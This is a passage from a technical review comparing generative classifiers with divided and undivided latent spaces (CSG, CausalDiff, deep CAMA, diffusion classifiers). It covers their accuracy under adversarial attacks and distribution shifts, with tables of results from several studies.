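Liu and colleagues tested an undivided version of CSG on their shifted 0s and 1s, whose position predicts the class in training but not in the tests. This control, CSGz, merges the semantic group s and the variation group v into one latent vector that generates both the image and the label. They also tested CNBB, a discriminative method that reweights the training examples to reduce reliance on accidental correlations. These are average accuracies over ten runs:

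| Model | All digits centred | Random shifts around the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discriminative classifier | 42.9% | 47.8% |
| CNBB | 54.7% | 59.2% |
| CSGz (undivided) | 53.0% | 54.8% |
| CSG (divided) | 81.4% | 61.7% |

With centred digits, dividing the latent space raised accuracy by 28.4 points. This is by far the largest gain in any of these studies, and far exceeds the variation between runs, which was about 7 points for each model. Generating the image did not help much by itself, since the undivided model was barely better than guessing between two classes. With random shifts, the gain was 6.9 points, and CSG was only 2.5 points ahead of CNBB, which has no generative model.

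Liu and colleagues describe CSGz as CSG with the link from v to the label restored, but the network they built is also smaller. CSG's latent space has 50 dimensions for s and 100 for v, while CSGz has only the 50. Those 50 come from the last hidden layer before the label, so CSGz has to compress everything about the image into the layer most closely tied to the class. CSG can also use v, which comes from an earlier and wider layer. A closer control would keep all 150 dimensions and let v affect the label.

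The layout may also explain why CSG succeeds here at all. Position predicts the class almost perfectly in this training set, so training on the labels barely favors storing position in v over s. But v is closer to the pixels than s in both the encoder, which produces v first, and the decoder, which receives v one layer after s. This could make a simple property such as position easier to store in v. If so, part of the 28.4 points is due to the arrangement of the layers rather than the causal graph.

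Liu and colleagues ran the same comparison on 12 more realistic tests, drawn from three benchmarks. ImageCLEF-DA contains photographs from three collections, VLCS from four, and PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. In each test the model trains on some of the sources and classifies images from another. The gap nearly disappeared, with CSG leading CSGz by about 0.3 points on average. CSG was ahead in seven tests, level in three and behind in two.

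CSGz averaged about 3.1 points more than an ordinary discriminative network. So on these images, adding a generative model helped roughly ten times as much as dividing its latent space. The 3.1-point gain is less certain than the gain from dividing the latent space, because Liu and colleagues trained CSG and CSGz themselves but took the ordinary network's results from other papers.

Dividing the latent variables into two groups, s and v, also lets a model treat the groups as independent when it predicts. CSG-ind, which does this, beat CSGz in all 12 tests, by 0.1 to 1.9 points and by 0.7 on average. An undivided model cannot do the same because it has only one group.

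According to Liu and colleagues, the gain is much larger on shifted digits than elsewhere because their method needs both a misleading correlation to overcome and enough variation within each class to reveal that the correlation is accidental. In ImageCLEF-DA, image style doesn't favour any particular class, so there is little to correct. A further experiment fits this explanation. When they trained on only one PACS style and tested on art, CSG led CSGz by 0.1 to 0.3 points. When they trained on the other three styles together, which gives each class more varied images, the lead grew to 1.2 points. But this is only weak support, because results varied between runs by up to 1.9 points in the tests with one style.

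### Attacks on synthetic data and photographs

The division in CausalDiff is meant to resist attacks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues first tried the idea on 2,000 synthetic data points. For each one they drew eight numbers for s and eight for v from Gaussian distributions, and multiplied all 16 by a random matrix to produce the input. The label depended only on whether a weighted sum of the numbers in s was above the median. They then trained four small models and attacked them with 100 steps of PGD:

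- A *discriminative* model had the highest clean accuracy, but fell to 0% when the attacker could change each input number by 1.2.
- A *generative* model of the input given the class had the lowest clean accuracy and lost relatively little under attack.
- An *undivided causal* model, in which one latent vector produces both the input and the label, had the second-highest clean accuracy. It was 61.4% accurate at the largest change they tried, 6.4.
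- A *divided causal* model, in which only s produces the label, had slightly lower clean accuracy than the undivided one but was 71.8% accurate at 6.4.

The labels are balanced between two classes, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The undivided model was 11.4 points above that and the divided model 21.8. The division looks quite valuable by this measure, but more modest when judged by the smallest alteration that changes a correct prediction. Zhang, Chen and colleagues estimated the overall size of this alteration as 2.14 for the discriminative model, 9.58 for the undivided causal model and 10.64 for the divided one. Most of the increase came from using a latent vector to produce both the input and the label, and dividing that vector added another 11%.

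The synthetic data also suit the divided model unusually well, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues generated them exactly as the model assumes, with one group of factors that determines the label and another that only affects the input. Nobody knows whether the factors behind photographs can be separated so cleanly.

The CausalDiff experiments on photographs did not include an undivided version of the model. They varied the weight of the penalty on shared information between s and v. Without its purification step, the model correctly classified 65.04% of attacked CIFAR-10 images with the weight at zero and 69.14% with the best weight. The attack was AutoAttack, limited to a change of 8/255 per pixel. Larger weights than those tested made the diffusion model collapse.

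Setting the weight to zero doesn't remove the division, because the classifier still reads only s. The experiment therefore measures the value of the penalty. Zhang, Chen and colleagues evaluated on only 512 images, so the two percentages correspond to 333 and 354 correct answers. If the two results came from separate samples of that size, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.9 points, so the gain of 4.1 points could be partly luck. The comparison would be more reliable if both models were tested on the same images.

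A different ablation gives more insight into the source of CausalDiff's robustness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also skipped the search for the best s and v and read s directly from the encoder, again without purification. Clean accuracy was 91.99%, but accuracy under both versions of AutoAttack was 0%. With the search, clean accuracy was 91.21%, and accuracy under attack was 69.14% with the per-pixel limit and 84.96% with the overall limit. The latent space is divided the same way in both cases, so keeping nuisance information out of s is evidently not enough if an attacker can change s by fooling the encoder.

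The complete method took about 5 seconds per image on one graphics card, most of it spent on the search, compared with 0.011 seconds for an ordinary network.

Purification contributes as well. Averaged over the two versions of AutoAttack and StAdv, the complete CausalDiff method was 86.39% accurate. Accuracy was 81.77% without purification, and 77.48% when purification was kept but an ordinary classifier replaced the search and the classifier on s. The best competing method, the Robust Diffusion Classifier, combines purification with a diffusion model of each class and doesn't divide its latent space. It averaged 82.38%, about 4 points less than CausalDiff, despite using a stronger diffusion model. This is some evidence for CausalDiff's design as a whole, but the two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the divided latent space.

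On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, CausalDiff was more accurate than the Robust Diffusion Classifier under attack (56.25% vs. 53.12%) but less accurate on clean images (65.62% vs. 80.47%). Unless attacks are common, the 3-point gain under attack doesn't make up for the 15-point loss on clean images.

### The gains side by side

The table sets out what each control changed. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy.

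| Comparison | What the control lacked | What else differed | Test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CAMA and two discriminative models | division into M and Z | the controls do not model the image | vertical shifts; PGD | small; large |
| DIVA and a VAE with one latent group | three separate groups | simpler prior; one vector had to predict both angle and digit | unseen rotations | 3.3 on average, 9.0 at 75° |
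| CSG and CSGz, digits | separate s and v | 50 latent numbers instead of 150 | centred digits; random shifts | 28.4; 6.9 |
| CSG and CSGz, realistic images | separate s and v | smaller latent space | images from a new source | 0.3 on average |
| Causal models on synthetic data | separate s and v | slightly higher clean accuracy in the control | PGD at the largest change | 10.4 |
| CausalDiff with and without the penalty | penalty on shared information | nothing; the division remained | AutoAttack, limit per pixel | 4.1 |

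The largest gains from dividing the latent space come from data that researchers constructed around a known nuisance factor, by rotating digits, tying position to class, or generating the input from two separate groups of numbers. On images without such alterations, undivided models performed almost as well. The larger gains could still carry over to a real application with an equally strong misleading correlation, such as one between a hospital's scanner and how sick its patients are, but a designer would need some reason to expect such a correlation.

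The table doesn't include the comparison the reviewer proposed, because none of these experiments merges M and Z in deep CAMA while keeping the generative classifier, the labels for clean and manipulated images, and the fine-tuning.

### Searching for the structure

All of these designs fix the latent structure in advance. *AutoBayes* (Demir, Koike-Akino and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a program to search for the structure. Many of its datasets contain recordings of brain or muscle activity. In these, the nuisance factor is the person's identity, since two people produce different signals for the same intention.

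The program starts with a graph of the class, the nuisance factor, the latent variables and the input, in which each variable depends on all the earlier ones. It then removes links in every possible combination. For each resulting graph, the Bayes-Ball algorithm works out which variables should be independent, and this determines which networks the program builds and how it connects them. If a latent group should be independent of the nuisance factor, for instance, the program adds an adversary, a network trained to predict the nuisance factor from that group while the encoder is trained to prevent this. The program trains each candidate and keeps the one with the best validation accuracy. There are at most 256 combinations with four variables but 36,864 with five, so splitting a single latent group in two makes the search far larger.

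Demir and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with one fixed design, a conditional VAE whose decoder receives the nuisance factor and whose latent code is trained against an adversary. The fixed design was more accurate on three datasets, including a set of handwritten digits, but not on the others. They suggest that the relationships between the variables differ between datasets. The models their search found did better on every dataset, especially those that combined the predictions of several graphs.

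This evidence about division is indirect because the fixed design has a single latent group. A search also has an advantage over any single design because it can try many designs and keep the best. Still, the mixed results are a reason not to assume that removing nuisance information always helps.

One of the graphs in the search divides the latent space, but uses the division differently from DIVA or CSG. One group of latent variables has to predict the nuisance factor, an adversary removes the nuisance factor from the other group, and the classifier takes both groups as input. This could be sensible for muscle signals. The same reading might mean a firm grip from one person and a loose grip from another, so discarding who produced the signal would remove information the classifier needs.

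## Generative classifiers that have no division

Deep CAMA classifies by Bayes' rule and divides its latent space. Several groups have tested classifiers that use Bayes' rule without dividing the latent space. If these classifiers are also robust, the division explains less of deep CAMA's success.

### Seven ways to connect one latent vector

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma published the closest study a year before deep CAMA, which Li also co-wrote. Their "deep Bayes" classifiers have a single latent vector z, with 64 dimensions for MNIST and 128 for CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and frogs. Deep CAMA uses the same two CIFAR-10 classes, and its Z has the same sizes.

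They compared seven models, which connect the image x, the class y and z in different ways:

- GFZ: p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z,y)
- GFY: p(y) p(z|y) p(x|z,y)
- GBZ: p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z)
- GBY: p(y) p(z|y) p(x|z)
- DFX: p(x) p(z|x) p(y|x,z)
- DFZ: p(z) p(x|z) p(y|x,z)
- DBX: p(x) p(z|x) p(y|z)

G stands for generative and D for discriminative. F means all three variables are linked directly, and B (bottleneck) means the image and the class are linked only through z. The last letter is the variable that comes first in the graph.

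GFY becomes the undivided conditional VAE of Kingma and colleagues if the prior for z does not depend on the class. GBZ has the same links as CSGz, the undivided control for CSG. DFX is Sohn's form of the conditional VAE, and DBX is the deep variational information bottleneck. Zhang and colleagues later added both kinds of discriminative model to deep CAMA's comparisons.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma attacked all seven classifiers with FGSM, PGD, a variant of PGD with momentum, and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The generative models were generally more robust than the discriminative ones on both datasets. The table gives their accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on the photographs. The SPSA attack estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs instead of calculating them.

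| Model | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, SPSA | Photographs, PGD | Photographs, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 4.0% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 96.4% |
| GFY | 2.3% | 55.9% | 67.3% | 96.3% |
| GBZ | 29.7% | 79.0% | 83.9% | 95.2% |
| GBY | 7.4% | 71.0% | 67.9% | 96.4% |

A defence can look robust only because its gradients are useless to an attacker. If that were the case here, SPSA should have done more damage than PGD. It did less, so Li, Bradshaw and Sharma think this explanation is unlikely. However, three of the four models scored below 10% on MNIST under PGD, which is worse than guessing, so they were not usefully robust at that distortion, although they were more robust than the discriminative models.

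The choice of graph mattered a good deal. All four generative models have one undivided latent vector, but on the photographs GBZ was 16 points more accurate under PGD than any of the others. In the earlier comparisons, only one gain from dividing the latent space was larger, though the tests were different.

These experiments help separate two possible sources of robustness, modelling the input and averaging over random samples. All seven models average over ten draws of z, but DFX and DFZ still failed on MNIST under FGSM, the weakest attack, with a distortion of 0.2. DFZ contains a generative model of the image but can also predict the label directly from the pixels. So neither averaging nor training a generative model alongside the classifier seems to be enough. Compression probably helps too, since DBX was relatively robust to FGSM and making z smaller helped the bottleneck models against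 per-pixel attacks.

VAE-based classifiers had low accuracy on CIFAR-10 with all ten classes, so Li, Bradshaw and Sharma trained bottleneck models on features from VGG16, an ordinary image classifier, instead of on pixels. This raised clean accuracy to about 90% without dividing the latent space, and the combined system was clearly more robust than VGG16 alone.

Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, saw no demonstrable advantage over ordinary classifiers trained on attacked images in defences that rely on generative models. They suspect this is partly because an attacker can target the generative model itself, for instance by making a VAE assign low probability to a normal image. Deep CAMA's lead over undefended networks under FGSM and PGD therefore looks much like deep Bayes's, and we don't need M to explain it.

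### Why success on digits did not carry over to photographs

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) prove in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that even a highly accurate generative model does not necessarily resist attacks.

Their counterexample has two classes in a high-dimensional space. Nearly all of class A lies in a thin shell just outside a ball of radius 1, and nearly all of class B lies much further out. A thousandth of A and a millionth of B lie inside the ball, so a point there almost certainly belongs to A. The model matches the distribution of B exactly, but it spreads A evenly over the ball and the shell.

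In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, a ball of radius 1 has only about 5 parts in 100 trillion of the volume of a ball of radius 1.01. Spreading A evenly over the larger ball therefore puts almost all of it in the shell between the two, where A's data lie, and the model is nearly perfect by the usual measures. But inside the smaller ball, the model makes B about 20 million times more likely than A. An attacker can move almost any member of A (nearly half of all the data) inward by 0.01, and the model will confidently classify it as B. The model also assigns the new point a higher probability than the old one, so a detector that rejects improbable inputs won't catch it.

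Fetaya and colleagues also tested flow models, which are invertible networks that give the exact probability density of an image, so the gap between the ELBO and the true likelihood can't be the cause of failure. They counted an attack as successful only if it both fooled the classifier and escaped a detector for improbable images. The gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 3% to 6% of CIFAR-10 images. The boundary attack, which needs no gradients, starts from an image of another class and moves towards the original. It succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image and on no MNIST image. Fetaya and colleagues criticise the deep Bayes study for leaving this attack out and for using only two classes of photographs.

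One of their models had a divided latent space, with a small group of variables for the class and a larger group for everything else. It was slightly more accurate than the undivided model on clean CIFAR-10 images (84.0% against 83.2%), but the boundary attack broke it just as completely. This shows that dividing a latent space doesn't by itself protect a generative classifier, but it isn't a test of M, because the division separates the class from the rest rather than position from handwriting.

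Fetaya and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to variation unrelated to the class. You can predict most of an image's pixels if you know it is a 7, but knowing that it shows a cat leaves the pose, position and background open. A label with ten possible values can supply at most 2.30 nats of information, while the log-likelihood of an image is in the thousands, so getting the class right has little effect on the maximum-likelihood objective.

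To check this, they replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The classifier still got 98% of the digits right. They then blended pairs of images from different classes, where the images halfway through the blend should be improbable. On plain MNIST, every step of the blend passed as a normal image for only 0.5% of pairs, compared with 100% on CIFAR-10. With the photographic backgrounds, the digit model behaved like the CIFAR-10 model.

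A background is a nuisance factor, so this is a reason to want a model that handles such factors better. But the flow models already encode the background in their latent variables, and Fetaya and colleagues didn't test a separate group of latent variables for it.

### Score-based and diffusion classifiers

Better generative models solved the problem of low accuracy on clean images, but not vulnerability to attacks. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) used a score-based model, a close relative of the diffusion model. It learns which small change would make a noisy image more probable, and it can be used to calculate an image's likelihood under each class. It correctly classified 95.04% of clean CIFAR-10 images, almost as many as a comparable discriminative network (95.42%). Under PGD, it misclassified all 216 images tested, both when the perturbation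 was limited to 8/255 per pixel and when it was limited to 0.5 overall. Zhang, Chen and colleagues list the same figures in their 2024 comparison, along with 0% accuracy under StAdv.

This result weakens one explanation for the earlier failures. Unlike Fetaya's CIFAR-10 models, the score-based model assigned lower probability to blended images than to real ones, but it still had no resistance to attacks. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest two other reasons. Pixel-by-pixel distance measures similarity reasonably well for digits but poorly for photographs, and the model's latent space is as large as the image, whereas a robust generative classifier may need a small one.

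It also did little to improve accuracy under ordinary distribution shifts. Averaged over the common corruptions in the CIFAR-10-C benchmark, its accuracy was 76.24%, compared with 74.42% for the discriminative network. Without the three kinds of noise, which score-based models learn to remove, its accuracy was 75.71%, compared with 80.21% for the discriminative network.

The Robust Diffusion Classifier did far better under attack. It comes from Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*. To classify an image, it adds noise at many different levels and measures how well a diffusion model predicts that noise when told each candidate class. If E(y) is the weighted average error for class y and all classes are equally common, then

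p(y|x) ≈ exp[ −E(y) ] / Σ exp[ −E(c) ],

where the sum runs over every class c. This is Bayes' rule with a lower bound in place of each log-likelihood, and there is no M or Z. Before this step, the method purifies the image by changing each pixel by up to 8/255 to make the whole image more probable, whatever its class.

Chen and colleagues tested each part separately on 512 CIFAR-10 images. They used AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255 per pixel and adapted it to the purification step where there was one.

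| Method | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% |
| Purification, then an ordinary network | 87.89% | 71.68% |
| Purification, then the diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% |

An undivided generative classifier can be quite robust on photographs, but most of the robustness here depends on purification. Replacing the diffusion classifier with an ordinary network lowers robustness by only 4 points, while removing purification lowers it by almost 40. Still, 35.94% without any training on attacks improves on the score-based model's zero.

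CausalDiff without purification outperformed the diffusion classifier alone, but only when it searched for the best latent values, so its divided latent space may not be the source of the gain.

Chen and colleagues also show that an *optimal* diffusion classifier would be 100% accurate under this attack, and they conclude that better density estimates should bring more robustness. I would not read much into the 100%, because

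 the optimal model in their proof has the test images themselves stored with their correct labels. A slightly altered image then stays closest to its own original. The practical evidence is better. The gradients of their classifier vary little from run to run, and in a version with a single purification step, exact gradients were barely more damaging than approximate ones (69.53% accuracy against 69.92%), so the attacks probably weren't failing for lack of a usable gradient.

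*Generative Robust Classification* (2022) instead builds a classifier from density models trained on attacked inputs. This classifier also has no division, and the paper reports accuracy comparable to that of the best robust discriminative classifiers.

### Shortcuts in realistic data

Attacks are only half of the case for deep CAMA, and undivided generative classifiers have a better record on shifts. Li, Kumar and Pathak tested them on five benchmarks where a *shortcut*, a feature that usually accompanies the class, stops working:

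- *Waterbirds* asks whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and the background usually gives the answer away.
- *CelebA* asks whether a person is blond, and very few of the blond people in the training data are men.
- *Camelyon* has tissue slides from three hospitals for training and a fourth for testing.
- *FMoW* has satellite images that differ by region and year.
- *CivilComments* asks whether a comment is toxic, which correlates with the groups it mentions.

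For images, they trained a diffusion model from scratch and chose the class with the lowest denoising error. For text, they trained an autoregressive model, which predicts each word fragment from the ones before it, and put a marker for the class at the start. The log-probability of a text x under class y is then

log p(x|y) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y),

and the classifier picks the class with the highest total, after allowing for how common each class is.

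They compared these models with an ordinary discriminative classifier and three remedies for shortcuts, which either give more weight to examples that are hard for a first network or rebalance the classes. They did not use knowledge of the shortcut to train or select any model. Each entry gives accuracy on data like the training data, then accuracy after the shift or on the worst-affected group. The middle column shows whichever remedy did best on the second measure.

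| Benchmark | Ordinary classifier | Best remedy | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8%, 32.2% | 88.1%, 32.9% | 96.8%, 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4%, 50.5% | 94.1%, 68.9% | 91.2%, 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2%, 78.3% | 95.2%, 78.3% | 98.3%, 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1%, 27.5% | 52.1%, 31.8% | 62.8%, 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6%, 53.3% | 90.1%, 58.1% | 79.8%, 61.4% |

The generative classifier had the best second number on all five datasets. The gain on Waterbirds is very large, although some of it may come from a pretrained network that compresses the images first. With a simple linear compression instead, accuracy on the worst group fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still nearly twice the accuracy of the best remedy. On Camelyon, the simple compression did better than the pretrained one.

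The Camelyon result matters most for the argument about division. DIVA uses hospital or patient labels to give differences between hospitals or patients their own group of latent variables. The generative classifier had no hospital labels and no separate group, yet it beat the ordinary classifier by 12.5 points at a new hospital. The study includes no model with a divided latent space, so it doesn't show whether division would have improved the result further.

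### Why modelling the whole input helps

Li, Kumar and Pathak explain the results by what each model still has to learn after it has learned the shortcut. A discriminative classifier can use the background to label most Waterbirds images correctly and confidently. Its loss on those images is then close to zero, so it stops learning about birds from them. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, including the bird, however informative the background is.

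Their measurements on CivilComments fit this account. The discriminative model's gradients on the majority of examples soon vanished, while the generative model's stayed roughly constant throughout training. They also added a generative task to a discriminative model, with the same architecture and number of parameters. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% without the extra task, 35.4% with it, and 61.4% for the generative classifier. As with DFZ under attack, modelling the input helped little when the model could still predict the label directly.

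*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) provides some contrary evidence. It reports that small discriminative classifiers trained on the frozen features of a diffusion model gain some robustness to attacks, though they remain less robust than the best networks trained on attacked images. Generative features can therefore be useful to a discriminative classifier, at least against attacks.

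A generative classifier still uses shortcuts, but weights each feature by how reliably it goes with the class. Li, Kumar and Pathak study this with a simple example in which the label y is −1 or 1. A core feature equals y plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A shortcut equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise, and they also vary its size. The remaining features are pure noise. Their generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a Gaussian and weights an independent feature by the difference between its class means divided by its within-class variance.

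With unlimited data, the core feature gets a weight of 2/σ² and the shortcut gets 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4. If σ is 0.15, the core weight is about 89, so the shortcut hardly matters. If σ is 0.6, the core weight drops to 5.6 and the two features count almost equally. The classifier then gets about 37% of inputs wrong when the shortcut points to the wrong class, compared with about 5% for a classifier that uses only the core feature.

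A division could still help here. A model that could put the shortcut in its own latent group and discard the correlation, as CSG-ind tries to do, would avoid most of those errors. In this example, its error rate on data like the training data would rise only from about 3.8% to 4.8%. When the core feature is reliable, an undivided generative classifier already gets nearly all of this benefit.

The generative approach has a further advantage when data is limited and σ is small. Discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, needed thousands. But at σ = 0.6, discriminant analysis did consistently worse than logistic regression, both on ordinary data and after the shift.

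### Where the approach loses

The table of benchmarks shows one drawback of generative classifiers, lower accuracy on data like the training data. On CivilComments, the generative classifier was 10.8 points less accurate than the ordinary one on such data, but 3.3 points more accurate than the best remedy on the worst group. On CelebA, it was 2.9 points less accurate than the best remedy on such data and only 0.5 points more accurate on the worst group. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the shortcut fails in use and how much those failures matter.

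The diffusion classifier also takes a lot of computation because it needs 100 noisy copies of each image for every class. Li, Kumar and Pathak call the computation required for diffusion-based classification "impractically high" at present. Larger models don't always help. On Camelyon, a model 5.5 times as large did worse at the new hospital, apparently because it overfitted.

More recent work also limits the claim about shortcuts. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) reports that Kasa and colleagues (2026) show that fully generative text classifiers are not inherently immune to them. For images, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) found a serious weakness in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*. They used Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image model, as a classifier without further training, by checking which description gave the lowest denoising error, and compared it with OpenCLIP, a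 discriminative model that uses the same text encoder.

The diffusion classifier less often attached a property to the wrong object, such as the yellow of a banana to a strawberry beside it. But it lost far more accuracy when the background behind an object was changed, and it relied more on an object's size and its place in the description. This is almost the opposite of the Waterbirds result. Both results can be right because the training differs. Stable Diffusion learned from captioned pictures and never trained on the classification task. Being generative evidently doesn't determine whether a classifier depends on the background.

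*Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026) suggests that further training can help a little. Tuning the same kind of model towards less typical images, without new image data, raised its accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by about 2%.

Diffusion classifiers may have trouble with backgrounds partly because they score an image by the denoising error over the whole picture, so a large background can outweigh a small object. A latent variable for the background might correct this, whether it is in M or in one undivided vector.
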